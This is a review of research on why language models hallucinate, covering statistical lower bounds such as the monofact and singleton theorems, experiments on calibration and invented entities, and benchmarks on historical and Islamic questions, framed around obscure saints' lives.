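hallucination rate ≥ *MF* − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and *MF* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. Such facts are called monofacts, and later papers also call them singletons. The last two terms are small when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and there is a lot of training text.

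The lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be much higher in general. Kalai and Vempala describe an artificial model that memorises every training fact, spreads a total probability of *MF* evenly over all other statements, and the rest evenly over the memorised facts. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is never above *MF*.

The argument does not cover two kinds of fact. Systematic facts, such as 17 being less than 252,395, follow from rules that a model could learn. Other facts, such as references to published papers, usually appear several times, so few of them are monofacts. Models still invent references, as the last section showed, so those errors need another explanation, such as limited room in the model's parameters.

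### Generating text and judging it

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues reached a more general result by comparing the task of generating valid statements with the task of labelling statements as valid or not, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half the statements in the Is-It-Valid test are true ones from real text, and half are errors picked at random.

Any language model can do the second task. The tester simply accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that

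err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_IIV is the share of test items it mislabels, |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration.

The factor of two comes from how the test is built. A model that wrongly accepts a false statement must give it a probability above 1/|*E*|. The test presents that statement with a probability of 1/(2|*E*|), so the model would generate it more than twice as often as the test presents it.

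The model can also reject true statements. Suppose the ones it rejects make up 30% of real text, and therefore 15% of the test, because only half the test is real text. A calibrated model puts about 30% of its probability on the statements below the threshold. Each true statement there has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they have at most |*V*|/|*E*|, which is tiny when errors vastly outnumber truths. The rest of the 30% goes to falsehoods.

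The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text consisting of those statements. Pretraining tends to shrink this gap because, if it were large, scaling all those probabilities up or down together would reduce the loss that training is designed to minimize.

Kalai and colleagues can then explain errors in generation by whatever makes classification hard. Models spell well because spelling has patterns that they learn. The model that miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" was poorly suited to the task. Birthdays have no pattern, so a classifier can do no better than chance on a birthday that the training text omits. It gets half of such items wrong, and doubling that half turns the whole missing mass into errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument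 published in *Nature*, the same team (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) writes that next-word pretraining creates statistical pressure towards hallucination.

### The singleton theorem, with numbers

For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues turned this into a theorem about singletons. They assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of equally likely possibilities and independently of every other question. A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. With at least 99% probability, any training method produces a base model with

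err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where min|*E*_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

If a model is asked for the day of the year on which various minor figures died, each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. If the training text contains ten million such statements, the third term is (35 + 96.7)/3,162, or 0.0417. If 30% of those statements are singletons, a perfectly calibrated base model would give the wrong day at least 25.3% of the time, since 0.30 − 0.0055 − 0.0417 = 0.253. If δ were 0.05, this lower bound would fall to about 20%. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model would be wrong at most 30.3% of the time.

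With less text, the third term swamps the rest. The table keeps the singleton rate at 30% and δ at zero.

| Statements (*N*) | Third term | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none |
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 17.7% |
| 10 million | 0.042 | 25.3% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 28.0% |

For 10,000 statements the formula gives −0.61, which doesn't show whether a model trained on so little text would be accurate. The large correction comes from the additional steps of the proof, since the Good–Turing estimate is already fairly precise for a sample of that size.

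The 30% in this example is a share of statements, not of people. If 1,000 statements give the date of Cicero's death and another 1,000 each give the date of a different martyr's death, half the statements are singletons, but 1,000 of the 1,001 people appear only once. The error rate also weights each question by how often it comes up in the training text, so someone who asks only about obscure people should expect a higher error rate than the theorem guarantees.

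In the theorem, the number of singletons only indicates how many other facts are missing from the training text. A model with perfect memory would get every singleton right, but real models usually need several exposures to learn a fact, so they will get many singletons wrong as well.

The sampling assumption is harder to defend, because Good–Turing estimation requires independent draws and websites copy each other. If someone duplicated every statement in a sample, no singletons would be left, yet just as many facts would be missing. A saint's feast day that twenty sites took from one calendar is not a singleton, even though it has only one source. Removing duplicates from training text, as developers try to do, helps, but a raw count of singletons could still understate the problem.

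### Experiments with monofacts

Because most companies keep their training text private, researchers have tested the argument by training models on smaller collections of data that they control.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. They trained these models on film records with six parts, including an actor, a director and a year. By repeating some records more than others, they varied the monofact rate while always training on 10,000 records. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%, roughly in a straight line. Miscalibration increased too, which may be why hallucination rose only half as fast as the monofact rate.

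Researchers further trained two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, all older language models, on invented biographies. The monofact rate, which is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models hallucinated less when it was lower.

To test the calibration term, Miao and Kearns deliberately made models overconfident. In one run with the smallest T5 model, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. They think the model became more likely to generate facts it had learned well and less likely to generate uncertain ones.

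In the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. The bound does not predict that difference. Miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate that the bound guarantees, but the actual rate can still rise.

When the sample size is fixed, a sample made almost entirely of monofacts also contains more distinct facts to learn. This confound alone could cause some of the extra errors in these experiments.

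Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a miscalibrated model could avoid hallucination. They defined innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training text. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, they proved that nearly all of this probability is likely to fall on falsehoods. If the model spreads it over many statements, most of them are false, and concentrating it on one doesn't help because that one is probably false too. A miscalibrated model can therefore avoid hallucination only by never producing anything new.

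This is a strong result about what happens once a model innovates. Das and Srivastava's lower bound on how much it must innovate is far weaker, because it equals the missing mass divided by a number larger than the maximum number of true facts. If that maximum is a million, the guaranteed minimum rate is below one in a million.

Their main experiment also provides little evidence about factual claims. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews, then had people and four language models judge whether each new output could be a review. The share of failures closely followed the innovation rate, but an output that fails this test is likely to be garbled, not necessarily false. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

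In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) test whether monofacts lead to correct new answers as well as false ones. They trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and to propose edits to DNA sequences. The largest models had 12 and 20 billion parameters. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, correct new answers are practically impossible, because nothing makes one unseen statement more plausible than another. The paper therefore adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible without settling whether they are true. If each has a 50% chance of being true, a model will produce on average one discovery for every falsehood there, and if each has an 80% chance, four.

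Discoveries rose steadily with the monofact rate in both fields. For materials, the test formulas were added to a public database only after the training data were collected. On unseen formulas from the same database version as the training data, the 20-billion-parameter model produced more discoveries and more hallucinations as the monofact rate rose. As their theory predicts, when Uzunoglu and colleagues trained the model on the same examples three or five times, calibration error grew with the monofact rate and the link between that rate and discoveries disappeared.

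They also controlled for the confound, at least for discoveries, by training models on 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 combinations of chemical elements and changing only how many combinations appeared once. Discoveries still increased. However, they did not report hallucinations for this test, and their monofacts were combinations of elements, such as iron and oxygen, which can each cover several different materials. Together, the experiments support a link between monofacts and false output, but they don't show that the theorem's numbers would be right for a large model trained on the web.

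### Are base models calibrated?

The theorem guarantees errors only if δ is small. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested a related kind of calibration in over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. For a calibrated model, the largest group should be correct on about 70% of the questions where it holds 70% of the answers.

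Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on trivia, difficult factual questions and mathematics, as long as they answered without reasoning first. Small models did as well as large ones. Post-trained assistants were often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and the one trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but the one trained further on preferences between answers was not.

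This is good evidence for the premise, although it concerns answers to quiz questions rather than the distribution of all the text a model might produce. An average over a quiz can also hide problems with the rarest names. Zucchet and colleagues' small models became overconfident about people they had never encountered, which is the case that matters for an obscure saint. But overconfidence doesn't reduce errors. A model that gives 1 January as the birthday of every unknown person will be wrong about as often as one that picks a different day each time.

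The theorem applies to the pretrained model that an assistant is built from. Post-training can break calibration, in which case the guaranteed error rate no longer applies, and the assistant's true rate may be higher or lower.

### Does the model have to answer?

Abstaining would avoid these errors, since Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid reply. But a base model learns to abstain about as often as writers do in its training text. A biographer who doesn't know someone's birthday usually leaves it out rather than writing that it is unknown. If nearly every passage that raises the question also answers it, a calibrated model will nearly always answer too.

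Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid hallucination entirely by looking up a fixed list of questions in a database, doing sums on a calculator and otherwise replying "I don't know". Such a system would imitate ordinary text poorly. On OpenAI's website, they call it a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. Post-training could teach an assistant to abstain, but most tests give no credit for it.

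### A feast day and a martyr's death

Kalai and Vempala show that their bound can be applied to each type of fact separately, so it may cover some claims about a saint but not others. None of these experiments included saints, so the comparison below is inferred from the premises.

A saint's feast day is much like a birthday. There are 364 wrong answers, and neither the saint's name nor other saints' feasts help much in finding the right one. Exceptions include martyrs who died together and share a day, and saints whom different churches celebrate on different days. Texts that mention a feast usually give its date, so a base model would be expected to give one too. Calibration has not been tested for saints, but there is no obvious reason why feast days should be unusual.

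All three premises therefore hold fairly well, and the bound depends mainly on the singleton rate. That rate could be low, because many feast days will appear in the training text several times. The feast day is often one of the few things known about a minor saint, and calendars exist to record feast days.

The manner of a martyr's death differs because it follows a pattern. If there were only five possibilities, each question would have four wrong answers, and the second term of the singleton theorem would be 2/4, or 0.5. With a singleton rate of 30%, the theorem would guarantee no minimum error rate, however much training text there was.

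Some possibilities are also more likely than others. If 60% of the martyrs in the training text were beheaded, a model that gave this answer for every martyr would be right about 60% of them. In their lunch example, Kalai and Vempala note that models may hallucinate less about "predictable eaters", people whose habits a model can learn. Uzunoglu and colleagues would call beheading a statement on the frontier, with three correct guesses for every two wrong ones.

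The other two premises probably hold for a martyr's death. Accounts of martyrdom nearly always include how the martyr died, so a base model will tend to supply an answer. It could also be perfectly calibrated by answering "beheading" 60% of the time, even if it had learned nothing about that particular martyr.

The bound may apply again to more specific details. The date of the trial or the exact number of companions has many possible values, and the usual plot does little to narrow them down. Even a likely guess about the manner of death, such as "beheaded", is a fabrication if no text records what happened, no matter how many other martyrs died that way.

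## Does a familiar story pattern make invention more likely?

A familiar pattern does make invention more likely in small models trained on fictional people. When researchers strengthened the link between surnames and details such as birthplaces, the models became less willing to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, even though everyone in the training text appeared equally often. There seems to be no equivalent experiment on saints' lives, so any claim about saints is an inference from this and related work.

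Suppose a medieval calendar contains the line "9 June: Martin, bishop of Corvenne" (an invented example), no other text mentions him, and a model has not learned the line. If someone asks the model about Martin, a template could affect its answer in three ways.

A familiar story pattern could supply plausible details. Many saints in calendars were bishops, so "bishop" is a good guess, and here it would be right. The model can also infer from the pattern that a saint has a feast day, but not which day it is.

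The template might also make the model answer when it would otherwise have abstained. "When is the feast of St Martin of Corvenne?" has the same form as many questions with well-known answers, and a date usually follows such questions. The model would then give more wrong dates, even though the template doesn't suggest a particular day.

Finally, the model could borrow details from a better-known namesake. St Martin of Tours was a soldier who cut his cloak in half to share it with a beggar, and his feast is on 11 November. The model might give the bishop of Corvenne the same story and feast day.

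These effects should produce different errors. Plausible details would make answers about Martin's office more accurate, but not answers about his feast day. A weaker tendency to abstain would lead to more answers to both questions. Borrowing would repeatedly produce the same wrong date, 11 November.

### Patterns come before individuals

As the first section described, Zucchet and colleagues found that models learn the general statistics of biographies before they learn about any individual. Their further tests help explain why. In this first phase, models predicting an attribute gave little weight to the person's name and relied on the words that indicated the attribute's type, such as "was born in".

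To test whether attention patterns (which earlier words a model draws on at each point) affect how fast a model learns, researchers recorded one model's patterns at several stages of training and imposed them on a second model as it trained from scratch. With patterns from the end of the plateau, the second model skipped the plateau. With patterns from the first phase, it learned more slowly than with those of an untrained model. The attention patterns a model learns first therefore suit the template and hinder learning about individuals.

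Zucchet and colleagues also made some people appear much more often than others in the training data. This shortened the plateau, apparently because the model could build its recall mechanism from a few frequent names. But the model then learned individual facts more slowly, since the rarest people took longest to learn. If the same holds for saints, texts about Martin of Tours help a model learn how to recall facts about saints, but the bishop of Corvenne is among the last people it learns about.

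This explains why models have a template to use when individual facts are missing, but not how much the template influences their guesses. In these biographies, a person's attributes could not be inferred from their name, and the models' overconfident guesses about unfamiliar people no longer matched the population's statistics.

### When a common answer displaces a rare one

A model can also give the usual answer even when its training data contains the correct, unusual one. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this overshadowing, where a common association displaces a rarer one that shares most of its wording. One of their training sets places five invented events in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul. The questions about them have the same form, and a model trained on such a set tends to answer "Dubai" for all six.

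They measured the effect with a ratio, *R* = HR/RR. HR is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question, and RR is how often it gives that answer to the questions where it is correct. They then varied *P*, the number of common statements for each rare one, from 2 to 100, and found that

*R* = α log(*P*/*P*_c)

where α and *P*_c are constants fitted to the data. Going from 2 common statements to 10 therefore raises *R* by as much as going from 10 to 50, because both multiply *P* by five.

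In the worked examples, the rare statement appears once no matter how many common ones surround it. Fewer appearances of the rare fact therefore cannot explain the growing error, although the fact does become a smaller share of the training data. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues distinguish overshadowing from ordinary rarity because a more common fact can overshadow even a fairly common one.

*R* was also higher when the part of the question that identifies the particular case made up a smaller share of the whole. It rose with the logarithm of the question's total length divided by the length of this distinctive part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinctive part is "singer", one word out of seven, and a model completed the sentence with "Kim Jong Un". Questions about saints can also have a short distinctive part. In "Where did the holy bishop Martin of Corvenne die?", only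 "Corvenne" separates this Martin from several others.

Larger models showed more overshadowing in these tests. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), a follow-up, suggests that a larger model generalises more strongly and so extends the common association to the rare case sooner. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that larger models recall more rare facts. The training data probably explains the difference. The main experiments used a small set of artificial statements, so a larger model's extra room for storing facts may have given it little advantage.

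Large commercial models make similar mistakes. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper called *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, and it named Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws. This mistake closely resembles giving an obscure saint the life of a famous one, though a single example cannot show how common the problem is.

### Confusing similar people

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of confusion between similar scientists. For each pair, they wrote a short biography that broadly fitted both, added one fact that ruled out one of the two, and asked the model to choose between the names. For example, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity fits Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein.

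Hu and colleagues put 2,925 such questions to models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families, in eight configurations with different reasoning settings. Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately. Many errors remained even where the model answered these questions correctly, so a model can evidently state what distinguishes two people and still choose the wrong one.

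Their explanation is that associations from pretraining compete, and a frequent one can win as a shortcut. In simplified form, their theorem states that

P(shortcut answer) ÷ P(correct answer) ≳ π_s ÷ π_c

where π_s and π_c measure how often the shortcut association and the correct one occur in the training text. If the text linked "St Martin" to the cloak 1,000 times and to Corvenne once, the odds would favour the wrong Martin by about 1,000 to 1.

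To reach this result, the theorem assumes that the rest of the question does not change the balance between the two candidates. This is a strong assumption, since "of Corvenne" is in the question to identify the right man. Hu and colleagues accept that it can fail when a model's training text often mentions both candidates together and the model has learned to tell them apart. They also present the competition between associations as an interpretation of the answers, since they did not observe it inside the models.

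The models had often stored the deciding fact about the scientists, which is another difference from the two Martins. A model may have stored nothing about the bishop of Corvenne that it could use instead of the cloak story.

### Inventing facts about things that do not exist

If a name refers to nothing, a model that describes it in detail cannot be recalling facts. Tests with such names show how readily a model answers without knowledge, but they do not always show where the details come from.

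A model needs some ability to invent believable answers. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to continue lists such as 25 manga drawn by an artist who never existed. They used Pythia, a family of base models that differ in size but share their training data. Invented answers made up about 15% of the total for models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% for larger ones. The small models repeated themselves more, and none of the models abstained.

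Longer pretraining had a similar effect, and so did training to follow instructions. When Ivgi and colleagues asked Pythia models for biographies of very rare people, the larger models made more factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were false. These are old models, and the numbered list of 25 items pushed them to fill every line. The result still helps to explain why a weak model may repeat the same sentence about a saint five times, while a stronger one writes a full life story.

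A question can also prompt invention about well-known people. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) chose 400 of them and formed 1,500 pairs whose lifetimes did not overlap. They asked 14 models to describe "the famous meeting" between each pair, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Alpaca 7B complied 87% of the time, Mistral 7B 68% and GPT-3.5 4%, while GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 never did.

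Ravichander and colleagues searched training collections for names from meetings that three of the models had invented and found that the paired names rarely appeared in the same document. The models were therefore unlikely to be repeating stories they had read. A famous meeting is a familiar kind of story, but the question also asserts that the meeting happened. Because the test did not include a less familiar kind of event, it cannot separate the effect of the story pattern from that of the false assertion.

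In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues invented 200 microbe names, in four sets of 50, to vary how realistic the names looked. One set combined English words, as in "Crimson Horizon", and another combined Latin roots. A third joined a real genus to an invented species name, and the last joined an invented genus to a real species name.

They asked 57 models how much they knew about each microbe. The leading models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of answers, and the weakest in about 65%. If "limited" knowledge also counts as a false claim, the rates range from about 0.5% to 92%. These rates combine all four sets, so they don't show whether realistic names drew more false claims. The models also only had to choose a label, so the rates don't show how often they would invent details such as a habitat or a disease.

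In *PHANTOMBENCH*, the largest of these tests, Jung and Gonen (2026) ask for details about nonexistent terms and entities. They built 62,411 of these by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The benchmark has no invented people but includes 340 invented holidays, such as the "Octave of Florian", which sounds like the eight-day celebration of a saint's feast.

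For each item, they asked whether it existed, what it was, and when and where it happened or began. Another language model judged whether each answer was an abstention. The table shows the share of answers about invented holidays that were not abstentions.

| | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 46% | 94% | 89% | 94% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 12% | 53% | 25% | 37% |
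| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 6% | 5% | 1% | 2% |

Gemma and Mistral were much more likely to treat a holiday as real when the question was worded as if it existed. The same was true of Gemini 3.6 Flash, a recent commercial model, on a sample of 1,200 invented entities of all kinds. It failed to abstain on 9% of questions about existence, 14% about dates, 28% about places and 31% about meaning. Jung and Gonen suggest that models invent more when questions are open because more answers seem acceptable. If so, a model may be more likely to invent an answer to "Who was St Martin of Corvenne?" than to "When is his feast?"

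Llama's low rates look better than they are, because it also abstained relatively often about real things. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstaining answers by hand and found that 17% still included a false claim about something related. For example, Qwen 3 8B did not recognise an invented "Delta Air train crash", but then described a train derailment in Atlanta that had supposedly grounded a plane.

### Do invented names behave like rare ones?

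Jung and Gonen compared their invented items with real but rare ones, which appeared at most 15 times in the same collection of documents. They calculated abstention rates for each combination of eight models, four questions and two kinds of item. The rates for invented and rare items had a correlation of 0.777, compared with 0.306 for invented and common items, which appeared at least 500 times.

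When the models declined to answer, they admitted uncertainty, suggested another name, asked for context and so on in similar proportions for invented and rare things. With common things, they more often accepted that the thing existed but said the question did not apply to it.

This makes it reasonable to use models' responses to invented names as a rough guide to their responses to obscure saints. But a high correlation means only that the two rates rise and fall together, and they may not be equal. The comparison also covers only whether a model answered, and an answer about a rare real holiday may be correct, whereas any answer about an invented one is unsupported.

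None of the invented items appeared in the document collection, so frequency in that collection cannot explain why the models fabricated more about some than others. They fabricated more when a small language model assigned the name a higher probability (a correlation of 0.19) and when the name was closer to the real one it was based on (0.21). Both correlations are weak, but they are consistent with the idea that a familiar form encourages an answer.

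The second correlation could also reflect borrowing. Jung and Gonen found models that, without saying so, answered about a similar real thing, such as the "death-inducing signaling complex" when asked about "deathinducing excitation". Jung and Gonen have not measured how often this happens.

### Changing the pattern but not the frequency

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a familiar pattern from the effect of sparse documentation. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each and trained models on 10,000 of them, with 50 differently worded texts per person, so everyone in the training text appeared equally often.

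The experiment varied how well a surname predicted an attribute, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. With probability ρ, a person received the attribute linked to their surname, and otherwise a program picked one at random. If ρ is 0.9 and there are 100 possible birthplaces, 90.1% of people with a given surname have the birthplace linked to it.

Wang and colleagues also trained the models to reply "I don't know" about people absent from the training text, then tested them on 5,000 other such people. As ρ rose, the models refused less often. In a related test, models without this training increasingly gave strangers the attribute linked to their surname. Models with a billion parameters were no more resistant than models with 100 million.

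The models also answered fewer questions correctly about people in their training data, almost entirely because they refused too often. So the stronger pattern made them worse at distinguishing these people from people absent from the data, not just readier to answer.

One possible reason is that when a pattern is strong, a model gains little from learning about individuals. By the entropy formula in the first section, a model that doesn't use surnames has an average loss of log 100, or 4.6, on those 100 birthplaces. With ρ at 0.9, a model that has learned only the surname pattern has a loss of about 0.8. Memorising each person can remove only the remaining 0.8, about a sixth of the original loss. Likewise, when a martyr dies in the usual way, storing details about that particular martyr may reduce a model's loss only a little.

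In another version, Wang and colleagues linked one attribute, a person's profession, to a fixed wording of the question. Refusals about strangers again fell as the link became stronger. This version is closer to the stock phrasing of a saint's Life, but its result is harder to interpret. In the refusal training, only questions about strangers used the fixed wording, so the models may have learned to refuse questions with that wording rather than questions about strangers.

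The researchers also looked for this problem in existing models. They asked one model which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. On a measure of how much Wikipedia mentions of two terms overlap, "computer scientist" scored 0.0785 with the Association and 0.0099 with the Academy. That fits a guess based on profession. But Adve's name also overlaps more with the Association, so the model may have been relying on text about her in its training data.

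The synthetic experiment is good evidence that a pattern can encourage invention independently of frequency, at least in small models. It does not show that a strong pattern produces more false statements about real people. The unfamiliar people in Wang and colleagues' experiment did not exist, so every answer about them counted as a hallucination. A real saint's life may fit the pattern, in which case an answer based on the pattern could be true.

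A strong story pattern could make a model more accurate about whether a saint was a bishop, yet more likely to invent a feast day. Suppose a model has learned nothing about 100 real saints and is asked what office each one held. With a weak pattern, it answers for 20 of them and gets 16 wrong. With a strong pattern, it answers for 60 and gets 90% right, so only 6 are wrong. If the strong pattern also makes it readier to give feast days, the number it gives could triple from 20 to 60, and nearly all of them would be wrong.

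That outcome depends on whether a strong pattern for one attribute makes a model less likely to abstain on another, which Wang and colleagues did not test. In their models, learning to answer "I don't know" about some attributes did not carry over to the rest, so a tendency to guess may not spread either. Researchers could test this directly by asking a model for the dates of death of invented saints and invented bankers with equally unfamiliar names. If the model gave dates for the saints more often, the difference could not come from how much its training data contained about them.

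## What has been measured on history, saints' lives and other religious texts?

Nobody seems to have published a test comparing how language models handle saints and equally obscure secular people, or any other controlled test of models on the lives of saints, whether Christian, Buddhist, Hindu or Sufi. The closest evidence comes from history quizzes, questions about Islam, and archivists who receive requests for documents that don't exist. Models make many mistakes in these fields and sometimes invent things.

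### Historical questions

*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested 17 models on 827 questions in Arabic and had people check the answers. An answer counted as a hallucination only if the model stated something false with confidence, so "I don't know" did not count. On the about 240 historical questions, hallucination rates ranged from 29% for GPT-5 to 90% for Noon, a small Arabic model. The table gives hallucination rates for six of the models.

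| | Historical questions | Questions about Arab culture | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 29% | 33% | 25% |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 38% | 45% | 33% |
| **GPT-4o** | 42% | 47% | 41% |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 62% | 70% | 58% |
| **Jais** | 78% | 76% | 80% |
| **Noon** | 90% | 89% | 85% |

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary history questions, because Alansari and Luqman deliberately chose hard ones. They tested the 17 models on 1,153 candidate questions and kept only the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. They then wrote 500 more with the features that had led models to hallucinate, such as false assumptions, exact numbers and rarely mentioned facts.

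The whole set is difficult, so scores on the historical questions are more informative when compared with scores on the full set. Fourteen of the 17 models did worse on the historical questions than on the full set, and the median gap across all 17 was 4.5 percentage points. But 151 of the historical questions were also about Arab culture, and most models did even worse on cultural questions than on historical ones. The gap may therefore have more to do with culture than with history.

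"Historical" is also very broad here, covering any question that depends on people, events or facts from before 1999, including one about when scientists discovered the worm that causes schistosomiasis, a tropical disease. The results don't show whether models do worse on obscure historical people than on famous ones.

The language and region of the questions may matter too. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), which tests models on Polish school-leaving exams in history, cites an earlier benchmark, HiBenchLLM, in which models did worse on history from outside the English-speaking world, including French history. Much of the writing about minor saints is in Latin, Greek or other languages, so a test in English about English saints might overstate how well models do on minor saints in general.

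An older benchmark, HiST-LLM, covers a much longer period. Hauser and colleagues built it in 2024 from the Seshat Global History Databank, a collection of coded facts about past societies. It has 36,000 data points on more than 600 states and other political units, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that seven models from the GPT, Llama and Gemini families answered between 33.6% and 46% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Accuracy varied considerably by region and period.

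Those scores are dated, since newer models have replaced the ones tested. The questions are also about societies rather than individuals, and a multiple-choice test cannot show what a model would invent when writing freely.

### Questions about Islam

Islamic texts resemble hagiography more closely than general history does, because they include many stories about revered people and some follow a fixed form. A hadith, a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did, traditionally comes with an *isnād*, a chain of named people who passed it on. A model that has learned this form could produce a convincing chain for a saying that no collection contains.

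*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a model's answers to religious and historical questions. The researchers asked Fanar, an Arabic model with 9 billion parameters, 1,000 questions in each of four subjects. Experts then marked every false or unsupported claim in its answers.

| | Answers with at least one such claim |
|---|---|
| **Islamic knowledge** | 49.7% |
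| **Geography** | 47.5% |
| **Science** | 46.4% |
| **History** | 35.3% |

Fanar did much worse on Islam than on history, but only slightly worse than on geography, so religious subject matter is unlikely to be the main cause. A different expert handled each subject, and nobody matched the questions for difficulty or for how often the training text covered them. Only 20% of answers with five words or fewer contained an error, compared with 59% of those with 16 to 30 words, so a subject that calls for longer answers may look worse for that reason alone.

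The kinds of error differed more between subjects than the overall rates did. In history, 79.8% of the errors were wrong facts, such as a wrong person, date or place. In Islamic knowledge, 60.9% were errors of evidence, such as a wrong verse number, a statement credited to the wrong authority, or a detail that went beyond the sources. Across all subjects, Bekhouche and colleagues classed 11.1% of errors as fabrication, meaning an invented person, source, event or explanation. That share was highest in geography, at 28.7%, rather than in a religious subject.

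The researchers use "fabrication" in a narrow sense. For example, when they asked Fanar which prophet had built ships, it named Moses instead of Noah. They counted this as a misattribution, though it would be a fabrication in the wider sense.

Some of Fanar's other mistakes resemble the borrowing that could affect obscure saints. When asked which of Muhammad's Companions died last, it named the well-known Anas ibn Malik instead of the less famous Abu al-Tufayl. Ziani (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering*, trained a second model to check such answers. It flagged Fanar's answer as wrong, but also chose Anas when it had to pick the right answer from six options. In another case, Fanar credited one prophet's prayer to another, and the second model did not flag the error. Ziani picked these examples to illustrate types of error,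 so they don't show how often a famous figure displaces an obscure one.

Fanar is a fairly small model, and larger ones do much better on questions about Islam. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) cites a multiple-choice test of 10,013 questions on which scores ranged from 39.8% for GPT-3.5 to 93.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the paper's own study of what ordinary users see, participants in Australia and the United Kingdom put open-ended questions to assistants of their choice. The researchers compared six: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek and Dola AI.

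Akbar and colleagues found missing citations much more often than possible invented ones, which they rated as rare. Assistants commonly quoted a hadith without its number, or wrote that "scholars" held a view without naming any.

These results should not be taken as evidence that assistants seldom invent religious material. The ratings are words such as "common" and "rare", with no counts. The researchers wrote 50 questions but based their conclusions on 25, because the answers to the others were incomplete. Most of the questions were about mainstream subjects such as honesty, patience and fasting. A request for "a Hadith about intentions" has a famous answer, which will have appeared many times in a model's training data.

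An invention can also be hard to detect when it has no citation. If an assistant writes only that "the Prophet said" something, a reader has to search whole collections to check whether it appears in any of them. An exact but false reference is much easier to expose. The same problem arises with saints' lives when a model writes "according to tradition" without naming a text that anyone could check.

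In one question, Claude and ChatGPT were asked for the story of Moses and its lessons, the closest the study came to requesting a saint's life. Claude's answers were longer, more emotional and more like stories than ChatGPT's. Akbar and colleagues compared the style of the answers but did not count invented details, so it is unclear whether Claude's longer answers departed further from the sources.

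### Errors in an Arabic library

El Ganadi (2026), in *The Illusion of Knowledge*, describes types of error, including fabricated hadith, from a project to build a digital catalogue for a library of Arabic-script books in Palermo. She does not present them as a benchmark or give figures for how often hadith were fabricated.

In one classification task, a model classified an excerpt as being about Christians living in Muslim lands, although the excerpt mentioned Abu Bakr, Umar and Ali. These three early leaders of Islam are among the most famous people in its history. The model's training data almost certainly included plenty of text about them, and the excerpt was in its input, so this error is weak evidence about what models do with obscure people.

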